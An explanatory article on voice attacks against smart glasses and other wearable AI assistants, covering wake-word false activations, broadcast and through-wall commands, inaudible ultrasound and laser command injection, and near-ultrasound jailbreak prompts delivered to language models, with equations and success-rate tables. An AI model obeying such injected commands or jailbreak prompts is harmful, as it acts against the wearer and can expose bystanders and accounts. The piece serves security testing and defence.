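# Voice Attacks on Smart Glasses and Other Wearable AI Assistants, and How to Test for Them

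## How does a spoken command become an action on smart glasses?

Smart glasses are spectacles with microphones, small speakers, a wireless link to a phone and usually a camera. The wearer talks to an AI assistant, which answers aloud or carries out tasks such as making calls, taking photos or sending messages. Some earbuds and pendants offer part of the same service. The microphones on all these devices also pick up other people, which voice attacks exploit. In a voice attack, someone gets the assistant to act on sound, or on data that takes the place of sound, that the wearer never meant as a command. The wearer is the person whose commands the device should obey, and a bystander is anyone else within range of its microphones.

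EssilorLuxottica, which makes Ray-Ban and Oakley glasses with Meta, sold more than 7 million AI glasses in 2025, according to its *Q4/FY 2025 Results* (2026). It had sold two million between late 2023 and February 2025, according to Road to VR's *Meta Sold Over 7 Million Smart Glasses Last Year*. Growth has since slowed. Smart-glasses sales rose 20% in the third quarter of 2026, after rising almost 100% in the second, according to Smirnova's *EssilorLuxottica bat les attentes au T3 malgré un ralentissement des lunettes connectées*. The group's wearables business, which includes its Nuance Audio hearing glasses, took €486 million that quarter. Google and Samsung opened preorders for 30 rival models on 12 November 2026, with sales in Korea and the United States due to start on 10 December, according to The Korea Times' *Preorders open for Samsung, Google, Gentle Monster smart glasses* (2026).

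In *AuthGlass*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) call the security of voice interfaces on smart glasses underexplored. They built their own frame with 16 microphone channels to study it. Much of the other evidence on voice attacks comes from phones, smart speakers and laboratory prototypes.

### One command, step by step

Suppose the wearer says "Hey Meta, send Ana a message that I am late." In At Scale Conference's *Advancing AI Wearables*, Meta's engineers described how the first Ray-Ban Meta glasses handle such a request. Newer models and other makers' glasses may divide the work differently, but the steps are much the same.

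The microphones first pick up the spoken command. Ray-Ban Meta glasses have five, spread along the frame. Software can combine their signals to favour the wearer's mouth over the traffic, which makes the speech clearer but does not establish whose speech it is. On the prototype that Xu and colleagues built, the microphone in the middle of the frame received the most energy from the wearer's voice, and microphones farther from the mouth received less. A device can use this difference to test whether the wearer is speaking, but only if it is designed to do so.

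The next step is detecting the wake word, the phrase that makes the assistant start listening for a command. The Ray-Ban Meta has a low-power microcontroller used only for this. A detector of this kind scores how closely each short stretch of sound resembles "Hey Meta" and starts the assistant when the score passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more of the wearer's own calls but also causes more accidental activations. Meta calls these "false wakes" and deletes the recordings within 90 days of detecting them, according to its *AI Glasses Voice Privacy Notice* (2025). The notice describes checking the words but doesn't mention comparing the speaker's voice with the wearer's. At Meta's Connect event in 2025, a chef said "Start Live AI" and started that mode on every pair of the glasses in the building, according to Meta's Andrew Bosworth in Virtual Reality News.

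The wearer can also start the assistant by pressing and holding the touchpad. Some commands need neither step. "Pause music" works while music is playing, and "play message" works after the glasses have announced a new message.

The frame's main chip then converts the speech to text. The speech recogniser looks for the most likely sentence given the sound, so it can produce "send Ana a message that I am late" whether the words come from the wearer, a stranger or a loudspeaker. It may also write "Ana" as "Anna". To keep the response fast, Meta's engineers measure the delay from the end of the wearer's speech to the action, and they let the system guess the likely action from the first few words and prepare for it. Any check of who is speaking has to fit into that same short interval, which is one practical reason a maker might leave it out.

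The request then goes to the phone. *Seeing the Evidence*, a forensic study of first-generation Ray-Ban Meta glasses by Panta, Alsmadi and Baggili, describes Bluetooth and Wi-Fi Direct links between the glasses and the phone, and an internet connection from the phone to Meta's servers. Pairing protects the short-range link. The owner has previously connected the glasses to the phone, so the phone accepts what the glasses send. Xu and colleagues identify the weakness in relying on the paired phone for security. The phone controls access to the device, but it cannot tell one user from another once the device is unlocked.

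A language model, or a simpler program for routine requests, turns the sentence into a tool call, which is a structured request to run a function. Here it calls the messaging function with Ana as the recipient and "I am late" as the text. Ordinary software can check that Ana is in the contacts, that the wearer has linked WhatsApp, and that the app has permission to send. On the Ray-Ban Meta this happens in the Meta AI app on the phone, which manages the contacts and sends the encrypted WhatsApp message. Encryption stops outsiders from reading the message on its way to Ana, but it doesn't assure her that the wearer dictated it.

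Finally, a text-to-speech model produces the reply, which plays through open-ear speakers that leave the ear canal uncovered. If the product does not read the draft back before sending it, this reply is the wearer's first chance to notice a false command, and by then Ana already has the message. The wearer can also check the record later in the app, since Meta stores transcripts and recordings by default for up to a year. Panta and colleagues found that the app's local interaction log kept the assistant's answers but blanked out the wearer's spoken queries, while the copy exported from Meta's cloud contained both. They could link this activity to an account and to the serial number of the glasses, but neither identifies who spoke.

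### Text in the middle, or sound throughout

In the older design described above, one model converts speech to text and a language model then works on the text. An audio-language model takes the sound directly as input. An encoder cuts the recording into short slices and turns each into a list of numbers, which enter the model in the same sequence as its written instructions. The model then answers in text or speech.

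In the older design, an attacker using the microphone has to get the speech recogniser to transcribe their words. Software can filter that transcript, and a person can read it. But the transcript keeps only the words. It loses tone and distance, and may merge two speakers into one paragraph, so nothing in the language model's input shows that the second sentence came from a television.

An audio-language model receives all of that information and could in principle learn to discount the television, but whether it does depends on its training. Receiving more information also gives attackers more options, because they can use any sound that shifts the model's output, including sound that a human listener would not write down as words. Developers can run a separate transcriber alongside the model for logging, but its transcript may not match what the model responded to.

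The engineers' account of the Ray-Ban Meta describes the older design, and Meta's privacy notice refers to transcripts of voice interactions. A transcript in the log doesn't show which design a newer product uses, because either design can produce one. Testers have to identify the design before they choose their attacks.

### When the microphone stays open

A wake-word detector runs all the time and responds only to a fixed phrase. Several newer functions relax that requirement. A Meta help page describes a setting, on by default, that lets the wearer ask a follow-up question without repeating "Hey Meta". The microphone stays on after each request and turns off when no further request comes "after a little while". Meta states that the glasses do not react to speech that their software judges to be meant for someone else. While the microphone stays on, this judgement replaces the wake word.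 It concerns whom the speech addresses, not who is speaking, so it may not stop a bystander who deliberately talks to the glasses.

With Live AI, the wearer starts a session once and then talks freely while the assistant receives a continuous stream from the camera and microphones. Live translation must process other people's speech, so it cannot use a filter that discards every voice except the wearer's.

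Meta may extend the period from a session to a whole day. In *Meta added a privacy-safety feature to its AI glasses*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) cites a Financial Times report on prototype "super-sensing" glasses that would collect audio continuously and take photographs every few seconds, so the wearer could later ask about what they had seen or heard. Meta declined to comment on internal prototypes. A stranger's sentence recorded by such a device in the morning could reach the model in the evening, when the wearer asks a question that draws on it.

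### What the wearer can do by voice

The harm a false command can do depends on which actions the glasses can perform by voice. Most of the actions below come from Meta's *A guide to using voice commands on AI glasses*.

| Action by voice on Meta's glasses | What it changes outside the glasses |
|---|---|
| Phone and video calls; messages on WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram | Another person receives words, or a live view, from the wearer's account |
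| Taking photos and videos, sending the last picture, posting a video to Instagram | Images of the surroundings can reach a contact or the public |
| Describing a scene, summarising or translating text in view | A photograph goes to Meta's cloud |
| Reminders and lists | The assistant's stored records change |
| Translating a conversation | Other people's speech becomes input to the system |
| Music, volume and, in some cities, navigation | The wearer hears something different or follows a route |

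Meta also gives "call this phone number" as an example of a request about text in front of the camera. The wearer gives that command, but whoever printed the number decides where the call goes.

Google's announcement, *See our intelligent eyewear lineup and pre-order your pair* (Izadi, 2026), advertises hands-free help from its Gemini assistant. The wearer starts Gemini by saying "Hey Gemini" or touching the frame. According to The Korea Times, the wearer can check a calendar, add an item in view to a shopping list or ask for spoken translation in more than 70 languages. Tom's Guide's *Google and Samsung's AI glasses just launched starting at $449* also lists taking photos on request and checking the status of an Uber ride. Xu and colleagues note that Rokid, another maker, supports payment by voice.

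Earbuds mostly pass requests to the assistant on the phone, so what they can do depends on what that assistant is allowed to do. Pendants tend to record and summarise conversations, so an attack on one is more likely to corrupt a record than to send an unwanted message.

### Why glasses differ from a smart speaker

A smart speaker stays in one room of a home, which limits who can talk to it, but smart glasses go on trains and into shops and meetings, where the wearer doesn't choose who is nearby. Swierczynski's *Meta glasses' privacy protections neglect those being watched* describes these bystanders as the people at risk, because they have little say over recordings of themselves. The same people could also carry out voice attacks.

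The camera makes voice attacks more serious because a spoken phrase is enough to take a photograph on Meta's glasses. A light on the frame alerts people in view. On the Google and Samsung glasses, an internal indicator and a sound also alert the wearer, which gives them some protection against a photograph that someone else ordered.

Two other differences make smart glasses easier to defend than smart speakers. The glasses stay in roughly the same position close to the wearer's mouth, so the wearer's speech has a more regular acoustic pattern than speech to a smart speaker. The wearer is also normally there to hear the reply, whereas a smart speaker's owner may be out when somebody shouts a command through the window. However, the reply is quiet, and a wearer crossing a busy road can miss it. An attacker will often miss it too, and then won't know whether the command succeeded.

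### Three kinds of attack and four attackers

Voice spoofing makes a device accept speech as the wearer's when it is not, for example by playing a recording of the wearer to glasses that check voices. In command injection, the assistant receives a command that the wearer did not give. A spoofed command is also an injected one, but if a device doesn't check voices, a stranger can inject a command without imitating the wearer, for example by asking the device to message Ana. Manipulation changes what the model does with a genuine request from the wearer. For example, the wearer might ask for a summary of a talk, and a sentence that the speaker planted in the talk might lead the assistant to message Ana as well.

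A **bystander** can speak to the glasses or play a recording near them. Xu and colleagues simulated this attacker with loudspeakers placed 25 to 100 centimetres from the user's position. Their threat model also includes somebody who talks to glasses lying on a table. The bystander cannot touch the device or the phone. Their defence depends on the assumption that no outsider can reproduce the vibration that speech sends through the wearer's skull, or the exact pattern of sound around the wearer's head. A test programme should check this assumption.

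A **remote author of audio content** makes a video, podcast, song or voice message that later plays near the glasses or through the phone. One file can reach many wearers without the author being near any of them. However, the author doesn't control when the file plays, how loudly, or how far from the glasses, and usually learns nothing about the assistant's reply.

**An attacker within radio range** can target the Bluetooth or Wi-Fi link, which may let them bypass the microphones and every check on sound. They need a flaw in the link or a way to pair a device without permission, and they have to stay in range.

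A thief wearing the device speaks live and from the right position, so they will pass a check for a live wearer. Only a check that the voice is the owner's could stop them, and a thief with recordings of the owner may try to get past that too. On a design like the Ray-Ban Meta's, a thief who leaves the phone behind soon loses access to the contacts and the messaging app, and so can't message Ana. A colleague who borrows the glasses from a desk where the phone is also lying keeps that access.

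## Can someone other than the wearer give the glasses a command?

A bystander who wants to use someone else's glasses usually has to start the assistant first. On Meta's glasses, a spoken phrase is enough, and in September 2025 the assistant started when someone other than the wearer said it.

### What a wake-word detector measures

A wake-word detector is a small neural network. Its software cuts the incoming sound into slices of a few hundredths of a second and measures how much energy each slice has at different pitches. The network then estimates the probability that each slice belongs to the wake word. In a simple design, the software averages these estimates over roughly the time it takes to say "Hey Meta". If the estimates in that window are p₁ to pₙ, the assistant starts when

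(p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n ≥ θ

where θ is the threshold. Many products add a larger model that checks the same stretch of sound again before the assistant responds.

A detector makes this decision so often that even a tiny error rate matters. At ten times a second over a 16-hour day, it makes 576,000 decisions. If one in a million goes wrong, the wearer gets an accidental activation about every two days.

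The detector doesn't check who is speaking. Engineers train the network on recordings of many people with different accents so that the score stays high whoever says the phrase. Recognising a particular person needs a separate model, trained to ignore the words and compare the voices. Raising the threshold only makes the detector require clearer pronunciation, so a stranger who says the phrase clearly still passes, and a wearer who mumbles it may not. A loudspeaker also passes if it reproduces the phrase well enough.

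### The Connect keynote of September 2025

Meta demonstrated Live AI, the glasses' continuous mode, at its Connect keynote on 17 September 2025. Jack Mancuso, a chef and influencer, was in a kitchen on Meta's campus, and the venue's speakers carried his voice to the audience. According to UploadVR's *Meta Explains Why Its Connect Live Demos Failed On-Stage* (2025), he said "Hey Meta, start Live AI" and the assistant complimented him on his soy sauce and other ingredients. When he asked what to do first to make a steak sauce, it repeatedly told him that he had already combined the base ingredients. Mancuso and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, both blamed the Wi-Fi, as Fortune (2025) reported the next day.

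Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, later gave a different explanation on Instagram. Mancuso's command had started Live AI on every pair of Ray-Ban Meta glasses in the building. To isolate the demonstration, Meta had routed Live AI traffic from the building's Wi-Fi access points to a development server, which was overloaded by traffic from all the glasses at once. "We DDoS'd ourselves," TechRadar quotes Bosworth as saying, a reference to attacks that overload a server with traffic from many sources. The rehearsal had gone smoothly because there were far fewer glasses in the building.

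The server fault may explain the bad cooking advice, although UploadVR notes that Bosworth never explained why an overloaded server would repeat one particular answer. The server might have returned stored replies from the rehearsal, or Meta might have partly staged the demonstration. Either way, the audience's glasses had responded to a man in another room before the server failed. If Meta had left the traffic on its ordinary servers, those servers might have handled the extra sessions, and the public might never have heard about the activation.

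Bosworth called the keynote's problems demo failures, not product failures, according to Engadget's *Meta CTO explains the cause of its embarrassing smart glasses demo failures* (2025). That is fair for the server, which Meta had set up specially for the event, but less fair for the activation, because the same thing could happen wherever a loudspeaker plays the phrase near several wearers.

The case shows that someone other than the wearer could start the glasses, but not how often one bystander with an ordinary voice would succeed. It rests on the account of one executive, Bosworth, who didn't say how many glasses responded, how loud the command was, or how far the glasses were from the speakers. The overload doesn't show how many responded, because a development server may have little capacity. Bosworth mentioned 2,500 to 3,000 radios in the room, but he was talking about wireless devices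 in general.

### Has Meta changed this?

UploadVR noted in 2025 that Meta AI had no voice authentication, whereas Alexa, Google's assistant and Siri could all restrict sensitive commands to a recognised voice. It is unclear whether Meta has since changed what wakes the glasses. Entries from around May 2026 in Meta's *AI glasses release notes* concern photo imports, a deeper sleep mode and more translation languages. Financial Express' *Meta Connect 2026* (2026) lists six microphones and a customisable action button for the third-generation Ray-Ban Meta, but no check on who is speaking. Meta could have changed the detector without announcing it, so testers should repeat the Connect scenario on current software.

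The consequences of a false activation are growing. At Connect 2026, Meta said it planned to bring Muse, its AI agent, to its glasses (L.A. Times, *Meta's new wearables bring an AI agent, cameras and fresh privacy concerns*, 2026). Muse can send emails, book travel, fill in forms and make purchases, according to Financial Express, and wearers will be able to start it hands-free. On glasses with Muse, a bystander who can start the assistant may be able to reach the wearer's linked accounts as well as the camera.

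Wearers can switch off "Hey Meta" in the app and start the assistant from the touchpad, as Android Central's *I protect my privacy while using Meta smart glasses* explains. This stops a bystander from waking the glasses by voice, but the wearer loses hands-free use, which is a main reason to buy the product.

The Oakley Meta Vanguard, a sports model, has voice shortcuts that let the wearer take a photo or start a video with a single word and no wake word. The shortcuts are off by default, but the wearer can turn them on by voice, according to a Meta help page. If the glasses don't check who is speaking, a bystander could turn the shortcuts on too, and after that, saying one of those words in conversation might operate the camera.

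### Advertisements that wake devices

Television had already caused the same problem for smart speakers. In April 2017, Burger King ran an advertisement in which an actor asked Google's assistant about the Whopper burger, and Google Home speakers in viewers' homes began reading out an answer. Google stopped its speakers from responding within hours. Road to VR's *Why Ray-Ban Meta Glasses Failed on Stage at Connect* calls the Connect failure foreseeable, because advertisements containing "Hey Google" or "Hey Alexa" have long set off nearby speakers. It adds that some of these incidents led to online orders, but gives no example.

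One countermeasure is to recognise the advertisement. Amazon's engineers have described a system that uses acoustic fingerprints, which are compact summaries of a recording that stay much the same when it plays in different rooms. An Echo speaker compares the sound that woke it with stored fingerprints of known advertisements. Amazon's servers also check whether the same sound is arriving from many homes at once, which suggests a broadcast, and if so they stop the speakers from responding.

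Fingerprinting would help glasses too. Many pairs at Connect picked up the same words in the same second, so checking for simultaneous sound might have caught the command even though no recording of it existed beforehand. But fingerprinting can't catch a bystander who speaks once to one pair of glasses, because the words match no stored recording and reach no other device.

### Commands through doors, windows and walls

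An attacker who has chosen a target can prepare the voice, volume and position. In *BarrierBypass*, Walker, Zhang and colleagues (2023) measured how well this works on two smart speakers, an Amazon Echo Dot 2 and a Google Home mini. They played ordinary, audible commands from a cheap portable loudspeaker on the other side of a door, a double-glazed window or a section of interior wall. For the wall tests, they built a soundproof box so that sound could reach the smart speaker only through the wall.

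The command was the wake word followed by one word that would disarm a home alarm. The researchers used twelve voices, six recorded from volunteers and six synthetic. They played each voice at 65, 75 and 85 decibels, which correspond to conversation, loud speech and a very loud loudspeaker. They tested ten combinations of barrier and distance, with ten attempts per setting, and ran 7,200 trials in all. The sound travelled through the air in every trial, and the rooms were quiet.

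At 65 decibels, no command got through any barrier. The table gives the results at 85 decibels. The averages are calculated from the success rates that Walker and colleagues list for each of the twelve voices.

| Barrier, and distance from it to the smart speaker | Echo Dot 2: average of all voices | Echo Dot 2: best voice | Google Home mini: average of all voices | Google Home mini: best voice |
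|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall without insulation, 0.1 m | 27% | 100% | 63% | 100% |
| Wall with insulation, 0.1 m | 18% | 100% | 40% | 100% |
| Window, 0.1 m | 15% | 90% | 17% | 100% |
| Door, 1 m | 49% | 100% | 29% | 100% |
| Door, 2 m | 36% | 100% | 13% | 100% |
| Door, 4 m | 14% | 80% | 11% | 80% |

Walker and colleagues emphasise the results for the best voice, because an attacker can buy the same model of smart speaker and find out in advance which voice works. The average success rate is much lower, and is a better guide to what an unprepared attacker would achieve. Against the Echo Dot, synthetic voices had a higher command success rate than recordings of the volunteers in every scenario. Through the window, no command worked when the smart speaker was half a metre or more from the glass. The highest measured success rate for commands through the window to the Echo Dot was 90%, although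 the abstract gives 100%.

Enrolling an owner's voice did not block commands in other voices. The researchers trained both devices on one volunteer's voice and then played a question in other voices through the door. The devices correctly classed those voices as unknown but still accepted the command.

The team also flew drones carrying loudspeakers up to the window. With a drone that made 73 decibels of noise, commands at 85 decibels succeeded in 40% to 100% of attempts, depending on the voice and the smart speaker. With a drone that made 85 decibels, commands at 90 decibels succeeded at most half the time, and no voice reached 100% until the researchers raised the commands to 95 decibels. The command has to stand out from the surrounding noise, which matters more on a street than in a living room.

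### From a shelf to a head

These percentages don't apply to smart glasses, because a bystander on a train has no door in the way. Walker and colleagues rate their door as blocking about 20 decibels, so a command played at 85 decibels arrived on the other side at about 65, before any further loss with distance. An ordinary speaking voice is about that loud at one metre in the open air, so a bystander might match the strongest door attacks just by talking.

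The microphones pick up the wearer better than a bystander because they are closer to the wearer's mouth. In open air, sound loses about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles. The wearer's mouth is roughly 10 centimetres from the frame, so the wearer's voice arrives about 20 decibels louder than an equally loud voice a metre away. Software that favours sound from the wearer's mouth widens the difference, but in a quiet room a bystander's voice may still be clear enough to pass the detector. To exclude bystanders, a maker would have to deliberately reject quieter or more distant speech, which would risk refusing a wearer who whispers.

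Walker and colleagues consider their attack suited to an empty home, because anyone in the room would easily recognise the command. A wearer would usually notice a stranger saying "Hey Meta" and could say "stop" or "cancel", which Meta allows during a response. That may be too late to prevent a photograph, but it could stop a phone call from connecting. The stranger also risks a confrontation. In a crowd or at a concert the wearer may not know who spoke, and one loud voice can reach many pairs of glasses at once.

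### Activation without an attacker

Glasses also start listening when nobody has addressed them. In October 2026 a Reddit user reported that three pairs of Ray-Ban Meta glasses from different generations had recorded private conversations without the wake word, and that the recordings and transcripts were in the Meta AI app. The user had turned off "Respond without Hey Meta", which allows follow-up questions without the wake word, according to Cybernews' *Meta responds to claims its smart glasses were capturing conversations without asking*. The white notification light came on when the conversations began, and the problem appeared after a software update. Other owners described the same problem, one of them during phone calls and while dictating to a phone. Meta's support staff suggested steps that included turning off microphone and camera permissions, which would disable much of what the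 glasses do.

Meta said that the issue "has been resolved" but did not explain it (TechRadar, *Meta says it has fixed an issue*). Android Authority, which first obtained Meta's statement, had been unable to reproduce the fault, according to UA.News' *Meta says it fixed Ray-Ban Meta conversation recording glitch*. The headline of TechSpot's *Meta's smart glasses were recording conversations without the wake phrase, company admits* (2026) therefore goes further than Meta's published words. In April, the owner of a second-generation pair had described similar behaviour after an update on Meta's forum (*Ray-Ban Glasses active without my consent*, 2026).

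A detector with too low a threshold or a fault that left the microphone open after an earlier request would produce these symptoms, and the reports are not enough to tell the two apart. They do suggest that an update can change how readily the glasses activate, so a test result applies only to the software version tested.

A false activation can also cause more harm than before. In early 2024 Meta's glasses took a picture for the assistant only when the wearer said "look" in the request. Since late 2024 the assistant has decided from the context whether it needs one. According to UploadVR's *Subcontractors See Intimate Meta AI Visual Queries From Smart Glasses*, this made unintended pictures far more likely when the glasses wrongly detect "Hey Meta". Meta sends some of these requests to contractors for rating. Reviewers in Kenya told two Swedish newspapers they had seen people undressing,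 using the toilet and having sex, as well as bank cards and documents. Meta said it filters the images first, for example by blurring faces, but the reviewers said the filter misses some.

Smart glasses can activate by accident, so a tester who plays a command and sees them respond can't be sure the command was the cause. Testers first need to measure how often the same glasses activate without a command in the same noise.

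### Can the glasses trigger themselves?

A device can also pick up a command from its own loudspeaker. *Alexa versus Alexa* (Esposito, Sgandurra and Bella, 2022) showed that Amazon Echo speakers carried out commands in audio they were playing themselves. The attacker had to get the Echo to play the file, but didn't need a separate loudspeaker in the room. Amazon's speakers, like most, use echo cancellation to prevent this. Software estimates how the audio being played will reach the microphones and subtracts it. The subtraction is never perfect, and what remains can contain a recognisable phrase.

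Smart glasses meet the basic conditions for this. Their open-ear speakers let sound escape a few centimetres from some of the microphones. The detector also works during playback, since Meta gives "Hey Meta, pause the music" as an example of a voice command. However, the speakers are quiet and point at the ear, and their position relative to the microphones never changes, which makes the echo easier to predict than in a room. Earbuds that seal the ear canal leak less sound, so they should be less exposed.

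An attacker could get words into the glasses' speakers through a podcast or voice message that the wearer plays, or through live translation. Meta's *Ray-Ban* (2024), an announcement of new features, describes a translation feature that plays an English version of what another person says in Spanish, French or Italian. If that person's words translate into a wake word and a request, the glasses would speak the command a few centimetres from their own microphones.

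Meta's Conversation Focus feature amplifies the voice of the person the wearer is talking to and plays it through the glasses' open-ear speakers, according to Tech Times' *Meta Launches Conversation Focus Feature for Smart Glasses on Early Access* (2026). If that person says "Hey Meta", the microphones could pick it up twice, once directly and once from the speakers.

After some requests, such as changing the volume, Meta's glasses don't keep listening for a follow-up, so that they don't disrupt playback, according to a Meta help page. This limits the risk somewhat, but the wake word still works, so echo cancellation remains the main barrier. The Echo result doesn't show that glasses would fail in the same way, because their speakers are much quieter. Testers could play a recorded wake word through the glasses at each volume setting and count the activations, with the glasses on a head and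 again on a table.

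## Can a command reach the microphone without the wearer hearing it?

The wearer may notice a stranger saying "Hey Meta" aloud. Researchers have avoided that risk on phones, smart speakers and the Apple Watch by sending commands as sound too high-pitched for people to hear or, on some devices, as laser light. The microphone converts either signal into what the assistant treats as an ordinary spoken command. Audible sound altered to steer an AI model is a different kind of attack, because it exploits the model instead of the microphone.

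### Why a microphone registers speech that people can't hear

A microphone turns changes in air pressure into changes in voltage. Ideally the voltage would follow the pressure exactly, but in real microphones and amplifiers the output also contains a small amount of the input squared. At the volume of normal speech this makes no practical difference. An attacker can exploit it by playing a tone above the limit of hearing, which is about 20 kilohertz, and making the tone's loudness rise and fall with a speech signal m(t). The algebra follows the model that Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *DolphinAttack*, use for a microphone:

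s(t) = a [1 + m(t)] cos(2πft)

output(t) = A s(t) + B s(t)²

B s(t)² = ½Ba² [1 + 2m(t) + m(t)²] + ½Ba² [1 + m(t)]² cos(4πft)

Here s(t) is the sound that arrives, a is the strength of the tone at the microphone, f is its frequency, and A and B are constants of the microphone. The last part of the third line is centred on 2f. The device's low-pass filter blocks everything above the audible range, so it removes both that part and A s(t). The constant ½Ba² makes no sound. That leaves Ba² m(t), a copy of the speech at its normal pitch, plus a weaker distortion from m(t)². The filter can't remove the copy, because the copy forms in the microphone and amplifier, before the filter, and has the same frequencies as genuine speech.

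The copy's strength is proportional to a², so it fades faster with distance than an ordinary voice does. Each time the distance doubles in open air, the tone's strength halves and the copy's falls to a quarter, a loss of about 12 decibels compared with about 6 for a voice. Air also absorbs ultrasound more than speech. Playing the tone louder helps only up to a point. The attacker's loudspeaker is nonlinear too, so at high power it gives off an audible version of the command, as Sugawara, Genkin and colleagues (2020) explain in *Light Commands*. They cite an earlier team that spread the signal over 61 loudspeakers to reduce this leakage and reached 7.6 metres in open space.

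### DolphinAttack: ultrasound from a special loudspeaker

Zhang and colleagues tested 16 device models running seven speech recognition systems, including Siri, Google Now and Alexa. In most tests the device sat on a laboratory table, with about 55 decibels of background noise and its microphone facing an ultrasonic loudspeaker. They counted an attempt as successful only if the assistant got every word right, and recorded the greatest distance at which this happened.

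The distances varied widely between devices. An iPhone 4s accepted commands from 175 centimetres and an Amazon Echo from 165, but an iPhone 6s only from 4. An iPhone 6 Plus accepted no commands, although the wake word started Siri from 2 centimetres. The only wearable, an Apple Watch, had one of the longest ranges, responding to the wake word from 164 centimetres and to a command from 111. The loudspeaker was very powerful, producing 125 decibels at 10 centimetres, and nobody was wearing the watch.

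Siri checked whether the wake word was in its owner's voice, so the team also tested how hard this check was to pass. They trained Siri on one synthetic voice and played it 89 others. Of these, 35 could start Siri. Once Siri was active, all 89 could give it a command, because it checked the voice only on the wake word. If glasses start for anyone who says the wake word, the attacker doesn't need to match the owner's voice.

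### NUIT: near-ultrasound from ordinary loudspeakers

An attacker using DolphinAttack has to bring special equipment close to the target. In *Near-Ultrasound Inaudible Trojan (Nuit)*, Xia, Chen and Xu (2023) removed that requirement by using frequencies between about 16 and 22 kilohertz, which ordinary loudspeakers can produce and most adults don't notice, though some young people may hear them. The attacker can put the command in a video, an app or a web page, and the victim's own television or laptop plays it.

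They tested 17 devices, including an Apple Watch, which their paper calls a Watch 3 in one place and a Watch 2 in another. Sixteen accepted commands from another device's loudspeaker, and the exception was again the iPhone 6 Plus. The table shows the greatest distance, in centimetres, at which at least 80% of the attacks worked.

| Loudspeaker playing the attack | iPhone XR | Apple Watch | Google Pixel 3 | LG ThinQ V35 phone |
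|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone XR | 3 | 3 | 4 | 50 |
| MacBook Pro | 9 | 10 | 20 | 130 |
| Ford Fusion car audio | 30 | 35 | 102 | 320 |
| Samsung television | 35 | 46 | 120 | 460 |

Attacks from the same television worked on the LG phone from across a room but on the watch only from less than half a metre. They also worked on an Echo Dot from 3.5 metres and a Google Home speaker from 3.2 metres. Neither speaker checks whose voice says the wake word. Xia and colleagues observe that attacks worked from farther away on such products than on Siri devices and Google's phones, and explain that the check tolerates little distortion. The LG phone is an exception because it also has the check. If the explanation is right, glasses without the check would also be vulnerable from farther away.

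Background noise reduced the success rate. When an iPhone XR played the attack to the LG phone from 25 centimetres away, every attempt worked in a quiet room. At 70 decibels, about the level of a café, the wake word worked in 80% of 100 attempts and the command in 40%. Mixing the attack with louder audible sound also weakened it, as did some forms of compression. MP3 files at a common quality setting lost too much of the near-ultrasound to work on Siri, but they still worked on Google's assistant, Alexa and Cortana.

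A device's own loudspeaker can also be used to attack it in this way, but the command has to be very short because assistants mute or turn down the loudspeaker soon after the wake word, in as little as 0.77 seconds in the team's measurements. Ten of the 17 devices still accepted commands from their own loudspeakers. The Apple Watch did not, which the team attributed to a poor loudspeaker or too great a distance between the loudspeaker and the microphone.

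In UTSA's *Researchers reveal inaudible cyber-attacks on voice assistant devices*, researcher Guenevere Chen recommends earphones over loudspeakers because earphones are too quiet for the microphone to pick up. Open-ear glasses fall between the two. Bluetooth also compresses audio from the phone before the glasses play it, which may remove the highest frequencies. Testers can easily measure whether near-ultrasound gets through that path on a given model.

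An inaudible command can still produce an audible reply. Researchers solved this on iPhones by first telling Siri to lower the volume of its voice. An attacker might do the same on Meta's glasses, but the wearer could still hear a reply to that first command.

### Longer instructions for language models

DolphinAttack and NUIT delivered short commands. In *Sirens' Whisper*, Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) set out to deliver whole paragraphs to language models, which act on instructions of almost any form. The speech the microphone picks up has to be clearer for a paragraph than for a short command, so they measured how loudspeakers and microphones distort near-ultrasound and adjusted the signal in advance to cancel the distortion.

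Their test case was the jailbreak, a prompt worded to make a model answer a request its developer trained it to refuse. They wrote the prompts with the help of open models, then sent them to models whose inner workings they could not see, which is called a black-box attack. In the standard set-up, an ordinary loudspeaker played the near-ultrasound to an iPhone 14 Pro one metre away in a quiet room. A speech recognition service transcribed the recording for the three commercial text models, while two audio-language models received the audio directly.

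The team used 50 harmful requests. Another AI model scored each answer from 0 to 1, first for whether the target complied and then for how specific and convincing the harmful content was. The table gives the method's best average score on each text model and its only reported result on each audio-language model.

| Target model | Input | Complied | Specific and convincing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-Air | Transcript | 0.94 | 0.925 |
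| Grok-4 | Transcript | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| DeepSeek | Transcript | 0.78 | 0.745 |
| GLM-4-Voice | Sound | 0.98 | 0.813 |
| Qwen-Omni-Turbo | Sound | 0.58 | 0.503 |

These scores depend both on whether the words got through and on whether the model then did as they asked. The wording mattered a great deal. When the team removed the structured template from their prompts but kept the same acoustic method, the compliance score on Grok-4 fell from 0.78 to 0.18. On DeepSeek, an older jailbreak technique played through the same channel did slightly better than theirs.

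For smart glasses, the more useful result is that the speech recogniser got only 2% to 4% of the words wrong in recorded office, park, restaurant and street noise at 50 and 60 decibels. An attacker who wants the glasses to message Ana doesn't need a jailbreak, because the assistant is supposed to send messages. Distance also had little effect, with a compliance score on Grok-4 of 0.78 at one metre and 0.76 at four.

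The team recorded on two phones and one separate microphone, not a wearable. They also didn't have to wake an assistant, so their results don't show how well near-ultrasound passes a wake-word detector.

One study tested whether people noticed the attack with 32 volunteers aged 21 to 63, who sat about a metre from a loudspeaker. Each volunteer heard a background recording with the hidden signal and the same recording without it, then had to say which of the two a third sample matched. Across five backgrounds, they were right 47.5% to 52.5% of the time, no better than the 50% expected from guessing, and they rated the samples almost indistinguishable. The study did not include children or teenagers, who tend to hear higher frequencies. The sound played at about 70 decibels, so the study also doesn't show whether people would notice the near-ultrasound alone in a silent room.

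### Lasers

Light can also put speech into a microphone, without using the squared term. Sugawara and colleagues varied a laser's brightness to match a speech signal and pointed the beam at a microphone's opening, and the microphone's output contained the speech. They found that light creates a current in the microphone's chip, and they suspect it also slightly vibrates the diaphragm, the thin membrane that normally responds to sound.

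"Light Commands", a paper on using lasers to send voice commands to microphones, tested 17 devices, including smart speakers, phones, a tablet and a thermostat, but no wearables. A device counted as vulnerable only if it recognised four different commands correctly three times in a row. All 17 did so at 30 centimetres. With a 5-milliwatt laser, the legal limit for a laser pointer in the United States, a Google Home and a first-generation Echo Plus accepted commands from 110 metres, the full length of the test corridor. Phones were harder to attack. Even with a 60-milliwatt laser, the maximum distance was 5 metres for the two Android phones and 10 for an iPhone XR.

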